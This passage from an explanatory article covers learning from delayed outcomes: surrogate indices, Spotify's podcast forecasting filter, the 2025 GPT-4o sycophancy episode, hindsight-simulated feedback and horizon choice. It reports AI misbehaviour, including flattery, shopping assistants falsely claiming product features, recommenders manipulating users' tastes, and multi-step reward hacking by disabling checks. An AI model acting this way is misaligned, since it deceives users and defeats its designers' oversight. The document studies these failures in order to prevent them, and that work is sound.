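After six quarters, someone who assumed the early gain would last would have predicted nearly twice the true effect. Because early employment only partly predicts later employment, the model shrank the early gain, which brought the index much closer to the true effect.

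With one quarter of data, though, the index was badly wrong but looked precise. Its standard error was 0.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.7. Such standard errors account for chance variation but not for failed assumptions. Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough because they already knew the true answer. For new programmes, they suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-run results in similar cases.

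*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to choose actions. A policy trained directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the status quo. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect on revenue were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual 18-month revenue. The index-based policy performed similarly to one trained on that revenue, but Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, note that this comparison had little statistical power.

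### Updating a forecast as results arrive

A surrogate index usually makes one prediction from a fixed set of early measurements. But many outcomes become clearer day by day, so an agent can keep revising its forecast. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) developed a method that does this for podcast recommendations at Spotify.

The reward is the number of days on which a person listens to a podcast in the 60 days after discovering it. An agent that waits for this number learns nothing about a new podcast for two months. Zhang and colleagues use a *Bayesian filter*, which keeps a forecast and a measure of uncertainty for each show and revises both as data arrive:

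1. From past shows, estimate the average listening rate on each of the 60 days, how these rates vary together from show to show, and how much individual listeners differ.
2. Start each new show with the average pattern of past shows.
3. Each day, compare the new listening data with the forecast, and adjust the forecast for all 60 days, including those still to come.
4. Add up the 60 days to get the forecast reward and its uncertainty.

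This applies the shrinkage rule to many signals at once. In an earlier paper, also called *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) estimated that with unlimited listeners, data from the first eight days would explain 50% of the variation in shows' average rewards (a correlation of about 0.71), and data from the first month would explain 95%.

Suppose a show's first eight days look two standard deviations better than the average show's, and individual listeners' records are so noisy that averaging 100 of them only reduces the noise variance to the variance between shows. With 100 listeners, the best forecast of the show's long-run outcome is 0.7 standard deviations above average, and with 1,000 it is 1.3. Even with unlimited listeners it would be only 1.4, because half of the variation in long-run outcomes depends on what happens after day eight.

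The agent then chooses by *Thompson sampling*. It draws a random value from each show's forecast distribution and recommends the show with the highest draw. If show A's forecast is 4.0 days with a standard deviation of 0.2, and show B's is 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the agent picks B about 31% of the time. If more data leave B's forecast at 3.5 but reduce its standard deviation to 0.2, the agent picks B about 4% of the time. The random draws also spread recommendations across plausible shows while results are pending, instead of concentrating them on one early leader.

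### What early feedback is worth

Zhang and colleagues measure how much the early data reveal about a show's average reward, beyond what completed 60-day records already show. They call this the *value of progressive feedback*, or VoPF. Apart from a small rounding error, their limit on regret is

limit with early feedback = e^(−VoPF) × limit when waiting for full rewards

In their bell-curve model, e^(−VoPF) is the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty with early data divided by the standard deviation without it. Before any 60-day record is complete, eight days of data from an unlimited number of listeners would give a ratio of 0.71, and a month would give 0.22. If the early data predicted the reward perfectly, the agent would learn as if there were no delay.

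The limit is very loose. With 200 shows and no data, it allows a regret of about 46 times the standard deviation of shows' average rewards, but picking shows at random would give a regret of only about 2.7 times that standard deviation. The limit is more useful as a guide to how much early feedback helps. In simulations with artificial data, the ratio of the two agents' actual regrets closely followed the predicted pattern.

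Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with real listening records from 200 new shows, after fitting the filter on 200 earlier ones. They compared their agent with three others that also used Thompson sampling:

- One waited for the full 60-day reward. It made uninformed choices for two months, then improved.
- One learned only from whether people returned on the day after discovering a show. It settled on inferior shows and stopped improving.
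- One saw the whole 60-day record immediately, which is impossible in practice. The filter-based agent did only slightly worse.

In another simulation, 60 shows were available at a time, and a new show replaced the oldest every day. The filter-based agent had less than half the regret of the agents that waited for full rewards or used next-day returns. The test was close to impossible for the waiting agent because each show left at about the time its first full rewards arrived. Even so, the test fairly represents a service whose catalogue changes quickly.

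When Zhang and colleagues replaced the filter's assumptions based on past shows with uninformative ones, the agent did about as badly as the one that waited for long-run results. Early feedback therefore helps only if the agent has information about how that feedback relates to later results. This method takes that information from past shows, so it has to assume that new shows resemble them.

### The Spotify experiment

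Spotify tested the filter for two months in an experiment with hundreds of millions of users. It randomly assigned users to one of two ways of ranking a home-page shelf of podcasts they had not heard before. Both used the formula

score = chance of discovery if shown × expected listening days after discovery

The control version estimated listening days only from discoveries at least 60 days old, and gave newer shows a fixed default estimate. The new version used the filter's forecasts. Zhang and colleagues judged both by actual listening over the 60 days after each discovery, so a misleading early signal could not have made either version look successful when it wasn't.

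| Change relative to the control version | Recently released shows | All shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Times shown to users | +2.15% | −0.02% |
| Discoveries per time shown | nearly +30% | slightly negative |
| Listening days per time shown | over +50% | +7% |
| Listening minutes per time shown | over +50% | over +10% |

The filter changed which new shows people saw without showing new releases much more often. For new releases, listening days increased more than discoveries did, and listening days per discovery rose by at least 15%. Across all shows, discoveries fell slightly while long-run listening rose, so rewarding an agent for discoveries alone would have favored the control version.

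This is strong evidence that the filter improved the shelf, but the gains for new shows were large partly because the control version had almost no information about how long people would keep listening to them. The results also include only listening that began with a click on the shelf, so they don't show whether people listened more overall. The experiment didn't test Thompson sampling, because both versions ranked shows by their scores without deliberate exploration.

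### How surrogates fail

Early and late results usually point the same way in company experiments. Sigerson and colleagues held a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, and most of the experts thought reversals were rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that being able to run more tests outweighs the lost reliability.

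These figures probably understate the danger for a learning agent. Companies tend to stop experiments with very bad early results, so the experiments that run long are not a representative sample. More importantly, an agent searches for actions with high surrogate scores. Suppose the scores of 1,000 possible actions follow a bell curve, except that ten are inflated by 5 standard deviations without any improvement in the outcome. The best uninflated score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, so the agent will almost always choose one of the ten actions with inflated scores.

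**Optimising a signal can break its link with the outcome.** Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on advertisements. If past adverts were informative, people clicked because they were interested, so clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait advert raises clicks without raising interest, so a model based on the past adverts wrongly predicts more sales. One workshop participant described a similar risk with apps. If use on day 7 has predicted use on day 60, a team could raise day-7 use by sending a notification every seven days, without creating a lasting habit. Adding more surrogates, such as time spent on the seller's website, makes it harder, but not impossible, to raise the signals without improving the outcome.

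**The link between early signals and the long-run outcome can change with a new kind of action.** An index learned from experiments on notifications can be very misleading when used to judge a change to how an app ranks content. Spotify's filter could make a similar mistake with a daily series that ends after a week, if most past shows kept releasing episodes. The first week would look excellent, and the forecast would include listening to new episodes after the series had ended.

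**An action can affect the outcome in ways that the surrogates don't measure.** Smaller school classes may raise later earnings through social skills that aren't reflected in test scores. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months.

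Hidden differences between people can also bias an index. People with more free time use an app more now and later, so the historical link between current and later use overstates how much extra use today would increase later use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how such differences can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. If a change adds two hours of use for each of 90 loyal customers and removes one hour for each of 10 who are close to cancelling, average use rises by 1.7 hours, but more people may leave.

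### Checking a surrogate with a holdout

A holdout can reveal all of these failures. The agent's designers randomly assign some users or tasks to the old policy and others to the new one, keep the assignment fixed, and wait for the full outcomes. They then compare the actual difference between the groups with the one the surrogate predicted. If the surrogate predicted 5 more working pumps per order and the holdout shows 2 fewer, the agent has been learning the wrong thing.

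The same data can help to show why:

- If the policy still predicts the outcome after the designers account for the early signals, it is probably acting by another route. Athey and colleagues found a large remaining effect of this kind when they used three or fewer quarters of data.
- If the same early signal now leads to a different outcome even under the old policy, the historical link is out of date.
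- If forecasts are accurate for randomly chosen actions but too high for the agent's favourites, optimisation has probably broken the link. Ordinary luck doesn't explain a persistent gap, because correctly shrunk forecasts are right on average even for the highest-scoring actions.

The holdout must be large enough to detect the effects that matter. By the earlier two-standard-error rule, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 200 outcomes per group, and detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 20,000. Sigerson and colleagues warn that many companies have too few long experiments to notice when a surrogate fails, though even a few are valuable for checking a surrogate.

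Noise that affects both early and late results can make a bad surrogate look good in these checks. If one group happens to include more enthusiastic users, its early and late results will both be higher, even when the policy has no effect. Across many experiments, this creates a false correlation between early and late effects. Sigerson and colleagues describe one solution, which is to split each experiment's users in half at random, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. The policy's true effect is the same in both halves, but the noise is independent.

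Holdout results also arrive late, so an agent that changes its policy every day could exploit a faulty surrogate for 60 days before the first full results reveal the fault. The Spotify filter limits this damage for individual shows, because each day of real listening corrects the forecast. An index that stops at day seven is not corrected this way, so its designers should limit how much the policy can change before the next holdout results arrive.

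## Collecting human feedback that reflects later consequences

Many chatbots learn from people's opinions of answers they have just read. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This works well when people can judge an answer immediately, but it is riskier for advice, because people rate it before they know how it turns out.

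### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

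A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the main signal and two points higher on user ratings. If the total reward is the main signal plus w times the rating, honesty earns more when w is 0.4 and flattery earns more when w is 0.6. (These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

The update looked good in OpenAI's standard tests and in its A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response.

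For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that A/B testers preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a channel to discuss its sycophancy before the launch. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

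By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the update was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The rollback restored a version from late March that was also somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

### A wrong target

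OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". "Short-term" here describes what each rating measures, not how recently OpenAI collected it. A thumbs-up records how someone feels on reading an answer and gives no weight to what happens when they act on it. Of the four errors that can mislead an agent, this was closest to too short a horizon. A step size set too high would instead make the model overreact to the latest ratings.

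The A/B testers also liked the new version, so users' preference for it was probably real and not due to chance. More data or smaller updates would therefore not have fixed the problem.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used a language model to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting a break-up message. Interactions with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average.

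Some conversations also showed that the harm had happened. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or judgement, often with signs of regret, but still above average when users had adopted a false belief. Waiting for consequences before collecting feedback therefore helps only if people notice those consequences.

These comparisons don't show how the same users would have rated a better answer. People who come looking for agreement may simply rate more generously. Biased ratings also don't always produce a biased reward model. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowering advice. Giving the reward model more answers to choose from didn't change the rate of such advice much.

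### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its first account, OpenAI promised to revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Its second account, on 2 May, gave a longer list of fixes that left out long-term satisfaction and focused mainly on checks before launch. Problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good, some users could volunteer to try versions early, and OpenAI would add tests for sycophancy.

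In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no weights, measures or results. It also said that it tracked whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. This measure would have favoured the sycophantic version, which had done well on daily visits. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

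These accounts are good evidence that OpenAI changed its launch checks, but they don't show how much long-term satisfaction now counts in training.

Long-term satisfaction is also an ambiguous goal. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported protests from users who found the newer model cold. About 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day. Their lasting loyalty doesn't show whether the model was good for them. Because they had chosen to stay with it, their satisfaction is also a poor guide to how satisfied other users were.

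### How hindsight simulation works

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing evaluators the probable consequences of an assistant's advice before asking them to rate it. A rating given before the results are known includes a forecast of how the advice will turn out. For example, someone who rates a shopping assistant before the product arrives is partly rating how good they expect the product to be, and the assistant has just influenced that expectation. An assistant trained on such ratings can score higher by raising expectations than by giving better advice.

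The argument compares two definitions of value. Both average the customer's *utility*, the discounted sum of the rewards that the customer gets after the conversation, over possible states of the world:

foresight value = sum over s of b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = sum over s of P(s | w) × U(s, z)

- s is a possible state of the world, such as whether a TV has the resolution that the customer needs.
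- z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation.
- U(s, z) is the utility the customer can expect in that state. It depends on z because what customers believe affects what they buy.
- b(s | z) is the probability that the customer gives to the state.
- P(s | w) is the probability that a simulator gives to it, using information w that leaves out the conversation.

In both formulas, the assistant's words can change what the customer does. In the foresight value, they can also change how well the customer expects that action to turn out.

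Suppose a suitable TV is worth +1 to a customer, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving without a TV 0. The TV on offer has a 10% chance of being suitable. If the assistant claims that it is suitable and the customer becomes 95% sure, the customer buys it. The foresight value, which is what the customer expects at the time, is 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.9. The hindsight value, which is what the customer actually gets on average, is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If the assistant admits that the TV is probably unsuitable, the customer leaves and both values are 0. Claiming that the TV is suitable therefore earns more reward than honesty when the assistant is trained on foresight value, but less when it is trained on hindsight value.

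In practice, the method works like this:

1. The assistant advises a real or simulated customer.
2. The customer decides what to do.
3. A language model simulates the outcome of that decision.
4. The evaluator sees the outcome and then gives feedback.
5. The assistant trains on that feedback with a standard method.

### Satisfaction up, utility down

Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each setting, the assistant could see the prices and eight features of three options. The customer had one firm requirement and had to ask the assistant about the features. The assistants were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model simulated the customers and the outcomes. For each setting, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations.

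True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase didn't meet the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The table gives the shopping results for the smaller assistant, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Training method | When the evaluator gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
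| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Right after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When the assistant was trained on immediate feedback, customer satisfaction rose while true utility fell. By the end of training, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have been better off buying nothing. In one conversation, a customer needed an 8K TV, and the assistant recommended the cheapest option and said it had 8K resolution, although its data didn't list a resolution for that TV. An assistant trained with simulated outcomes recommended the cheapest TV listed as 8K. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility for the restaurant and course assistants.

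The researchers then tested two trained shopping assistants, each on a separate group of 100 people. Participants chatted with an assistant using prepared questions and answers, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. After that, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

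| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings differed by 0.05, which is well within chance variation for groups of this size. Their second ratings differed by more than a point. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can fail to reflect a large difference in the quality of advice, at least when an assistant knows facts that the customer can't check.

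The study is weaker evidence about long-run satisfaction because the typical participant finished it in about five minutes and no one had to use the product over time.

### When the simulation is wrong or stops too soon

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to deceive, because nothing the assistant tells the customer can change the simulator's estimates. In the TV example, if the simulator estimated the chance of a suitable TV at 30% instead of 10%, the false claim would be worth −0.4, still worse than honesty. But at 60%, the false claim would be worth +0.2, and training would reward it. An assistant could also learn to steer customers towards products the simulator overrates, much as an agent can exploit a faulty statistical surrogate.

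In the shopping test, a weaker simulator lowered true utility only slightly. Under PPO, true utility was 0.12 when the 7-billion-parameter assistant's own model simulated the outcomes, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator. But the simulation mainly involved checking whether a product met a stated requirement. Predicting how a partner will react to a difficult message is much harder, and the errors could be large and all in the same direction.

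Other consequences may come after the simulation ends. The researchers prove that if it covers N steps, the difference it shows between two policies' utilities can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, total utility can be at most 100. Estimating the difference in utility from a 100-step simulation could give an error of up to 36 points, and reducing the maximum error to less than one point takes about 460 steps. These limits assume the simulation is accurate for the steps it covers.

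A simulated outcome can omit relevant information even when it covers a short period. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 model also had them. The simulation showed only the product the customer bought, which met the requirement, so the feedback would not reveal the omission. Liang and colleagues also trained assistants with full information about every option, which solves this problem in a shop with three products. Elsewhere, evaluators rarely see what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

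The language model that simulated customers may also differ from real customers. Its preferences matched those of the majority of 30 people in all ten shopping scenarios tested. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%.

### Asking people again later

A company can wait until users have acted on the advice and then ask what they think of it, instead of simulating the outcome. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser extension called BITE that does this (*Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, 2026). It prompts the user for a rating after a conversation with a chatbot. When it detects a later email on the same subject, such as a booking confirmation, it shows the user the old conversation and prompts them for a new rating.

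Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 conversations and fell in 32 of those. One participant confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the employer had repealed the policy.

This shows that later ratings can contain information that early ones lack, but not how often they do. Trust was the only one of five measures with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and the 71 pairs came from just eight people. If the first ratings were near the top of the five-point scale, most random changes would also have been downward. A related email doesn't prove that someone followed the advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the new ratings.

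A larger problem is getting people to answer. Even immediate ratings are scarce. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users of a chat tool for programmers rated only 0.6% of turns. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of people who used the chatbot service Character.AI, only 439 of 1,182 participants completed a follow-up about a year later. If the people who answer differ from those who don't, the results will be biased. For example, if half of all users end up satisfied, and 60% of the satisfied users reply but only 20% of the others do, then 75% of the replies will be positive.

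Opinions can also change because people get used to a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Some used a personalised version and others a standard one. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. A later rating is therefore most informative when compared with ratings of another version after the same delay and amount of use.

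Even then, people may be satisfied with something that isn't helping them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including one that lasted three weeks. When participants could choose between chatbot styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood. But by the end of the three-week study, people who used a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, which the researchers would have missed if they had asked only about the chatbot.

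### Measuring what happened

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring how people's lives change instead of what they think of the chatbot. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that did this with 2,302 people in the UK. After a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about health, careers or relationships, 75% of participants reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about this two weeks later, and the figure was 60% even for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. But the trial found no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation, so a company that counted followed advice as success would have judged the chatbot much more favourably than one that measured well-being.

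*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found a similar gap over a month of use. A chatbot that tried to build a relationship put people in a better mood than one that avoided doing so, by about 2.5 percentage points. This benefit shrank over repeated sessions and didn't lead to better psychological or social health.

Outcomes like well-being are useful for comparing whole versions of a chatbot, but they are too noisy to score single answers. If one version improves well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, the earlier two-standard-error rule requires about 3,200 people per group to detect it. One person's well-being two weeks later is almost no evidence of whether a single answer was good. More specific outcomes are less noisy, such as whether a shopping assistant's customer returned the product, or whether a coding assistant's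 program still works a week later.

### Having experts judge the likely consequences

Experts can give feedback much sooner, and they may recognise bad advice that a user enjoys. OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on scoring guides for long, complex conversations. Developers can use such guides to grade answers by their likely consequences without waiting to see what happens, though OpenAI's August post gave no evidence of how well the grades predict what happens to users.

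Agreement among experts isn't enough to show that they are right. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), three annotators read conversations between users and an assistant for cooking and home repairs, and rated each from the user's point of view. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with each other but only 0.24 with the users' own. The annotators may have missed things that mattered to the users. But the users' ratings were immediate reactions, so only later outcomes could show which group better predicted lasting benefit.

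An expert's judgement is also still a forecast, and a persuasive answer can influence it. Giving experts the relevant facts separately from the conversation would reduce this risk, for the same reason that Liang and colleagues keep the conversation out of the simulator's information. (Using expert approval in place of outcome rewards also shortens the horizon an agent trains on, which has its own costs.)

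Experts and users disagreed about a new version of GPT-4o before its launch. OpenAI sided with the users, which it later called "the wrong call". It could instead have delayed the release and run a test for several weeks, keeping some users on the old version, to check how people fared after acting on the new version's advice.

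## How long a horizon to train on

Training on a shorter horizon is sometimes better, even if long-run value is the only goal. A longer horizon adds noise to each return and gives errors in the value estimates more steps to build up. It also raises a safety concern, because an agent trained on distant outcomes can learn long plans that raise its score in ways nobody wanted.

### The effective horizon

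With a discount factor γ, the weights on present and future rewards add up to 1 ÷ (1 − γ). This sum is the *effective horizon*, which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 steps when γ is 0.999. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. A reward 500 steps away has 0.7% of its full weight when γ is 0.99 and 61% when γ is 0.999.

Take the earlier action that pays +1 now and costs 3 ten steps later, and suppose that the task never ends and every reward contains independent noise with a variance of 1. The noise variance of the return is then 1 ÷ (1 − γ²), or about 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. The two-standard-error rule gives the number of rollouts the agent needs with the action, and again without it, to detect that the action is bad:

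| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Rollouts per alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 5 steps | no number is enough, because the action looks good |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | about 20,000 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | about 130 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | about 140 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | about 1,000 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the later penalty only just outweighs the early gain, so the agent can hardly distinguish the difference from noise. At 0.999, the return includes hundreds of later rewards unrelated to the action. The best horizon here is long enough to cover the action's consequences but not much longer.

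### Short horizons when data are limited

Besides noisy rewards, an agent that plans with a model learned from a small dataset has to deal with errors in predicting the consequences of its actions, and these errors compound over a long horizon. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show that the agent should often plan with a lower discount factor than the one that defines its goal, even when success is measured only by the goal's discount factor.

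The researchers generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions, and set the true discount factor at 0.99. An agent saw between 5 and 50 runs of 10 random actions, estimated a model from them, and planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65, which corresponds to an effective horizon of less than three steps.

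Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. A policy in these problems picks one of two actions in each of 10 states, so there are 1,024 possible policies. If the agent knows the rewards and plans with a discount factor of 0, only one policy can look best, whatever it learns from the data about where actions lead. As the discount factor approaches 1, at least 256 can, which gives the agent many more ways to fit chance patterns in its data. They also prove a limit on the loss. When the true discount factor is 0.99, the limit for planning at 0.9 is 90 times the largest reward. Since no policy could lose more than 100 times that reward, the limit is useful mainly for showing the direction of the trade-off.

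A low discount factor works like the shrinkage of early signals. Suppose changing suppliers would cost a workshop the equivalent of 20 pumps once, and the new supplier is estimated to provide one more working pump in every later order. At a discount factor of 0.99, those later pumps are worth 99, so the agent switches. At 0.9 they are worth 9, so it stays. If only one eleventh of the variation in such estimates is real and the rest is noise, the best forecast is an improvement of one eleventh of a pump per order. That is worth 9 at the true discount factor of 0.99, so staying is right. If there is enough data for half of the variation to be real, the improvement is worth about 50, and the agent that plans at 0.9 is wrong to stay.

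Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that for several temporal-difference methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding a penalty to the training objective, much like the penalties used to stop other models from overfitting. In their experiments, how well this worked depended strongly on the size and type of the dataset. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a similar equivalence between a lower discount factor and pessimism about the learned model.

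But a discount factor shrinks effects according to their delay, not their uncertainty. It would shrink a contractually guaranteed fee due next year as much as a speculative gain expected at the same time.

The very short horizons in Jiang and colleagues' experiment also depended on the type of problem. Each action led to a random selection of states, so the effects of one choice faded within a few steps. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) derive limits on the loss from a short horizon that take this into account. The loss is small if actions hardly affect which state comes next, or if all states are about equally valuable. They argue that an agent that can't observe the full state may also lose less, because it has less control over what happens later. Neither result would justify a short horizon in a task where one early choice decides the outcome.

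Designers can choose the planning value with the data they already have:

1. Split the data into three parts and fit a model to two of them.
2. Find the best policy in that model for each candidate discount factor.
3. Score those policies in a model fitted to the remaining part, using the true discount factor.
4. Repeat with each part held out, and keep the candidate with the best average score.

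In Jiang and colleagues' tests, this came close to the best fixed value at every dataset size. They warn that a model fitted to a small held-out part of the data can make short-sighted policies look better than they are, because it contains too little of the real randomness.

### Shortening the chain of estimates

Another type of horizon reduction keeps the discount factor high and reduces the number of estimates between an action and its late reward. In one-step learning, an error in an estimate near the end of the task can pass back to the start, with more errors added along the way. Park, Frans and colleagues argue in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) that this buildup of errors explains why *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset, often fails on long tasks however much data it has.

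One experiment compared two versions of a DQN agent, one trained on one-step targets and the other on 64-step targets, on a combination lock with up to 4,096 states. Each state has one correct action out of two, and a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. Both versions matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step agent's values were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Each value estimate builds on a later one, so with 4,096 states there are 4,096 links between the start and the goal for the one-step agent and 64 for the other. If every link added an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the total error at the start would be about 410 for the one-step agent and 6.4 for the 64-step agent.

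Park and colleagues then tested methods on four hard simulated robot tasks, with datasets of up to a billion steps, about 1,000 times the usual size. Four standard methods all failed completely at rearranging eight cubes, even with the largest dataset, and a network 35 times larger didn't fix this. Their own method, SHARSA, shortens both the chain of value updates and the chain of decisions. A high-level policy picks a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead, using values learned over jumps of that length, and a low-level policy picks the actions to reach it.

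A fifth of the way through training on 100 million recorded steps, SHARSA solved a 20-button puzzle 91% of the time, while none of the standard methods exceeded 20%. On the cubes, it reached 20% with a billion recorded steps, and nearly all of its successes came from one of the five test goals. By the end of training, only SHARSA and a close variant had made real progress on all four tasks, but they had not mastered them.

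These tests are good evidence that long chains of estimates are a serious obstacle, but weaker evidence about noisy tasks, because the rewards recorded exactly whether the agent had reached its goal. A 50-step target includes 50 steps of luck, which did no harm in these tests. Multi-step targets from recorded data also rely on the recorded behaviour being close to the best over short stretches.

Park and colleagues kept the discount factor at 0.999, so late rewards still counted. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) shows what can go wrong when they don't. One example is a longer version of the action that gives a reward of +1 now and −3 later, with a large penalty that arrives after the training window ends. In another, the agent trains only on segments that begin after the decisive choice, so even unlimited data can't show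 which choice was better. These proofs concern small invented problems and don't show how often real tasks have this structure, but they do show that a short window can be unsafe however much data there is.

### Long plans that nobody wanted

More data and better value estimates reduce the problems above, but they can make the safety problem worse, because an agent that is better at maximising its score is also better at exploiting flaws in how that score is calculated. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designers would not want. It can take a single step, such as giving a flattering answer. *Multi-step* reward hacking requires at least two steps, such as disabling a check and then doing what the check would have caught.

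A long horizon can also reward an agent for changing the people whose reactions it learns from. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes shifted in response to what a recommender showed them. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. One recommender learned to maximise immediate engagement, and another learned to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. The researchers also scored the chosen items by users' original tastes and by the tastes they would have developed from seeing random items.

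| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by original tastes | Scored by tastes after random items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, with penalty for shifting tastes | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
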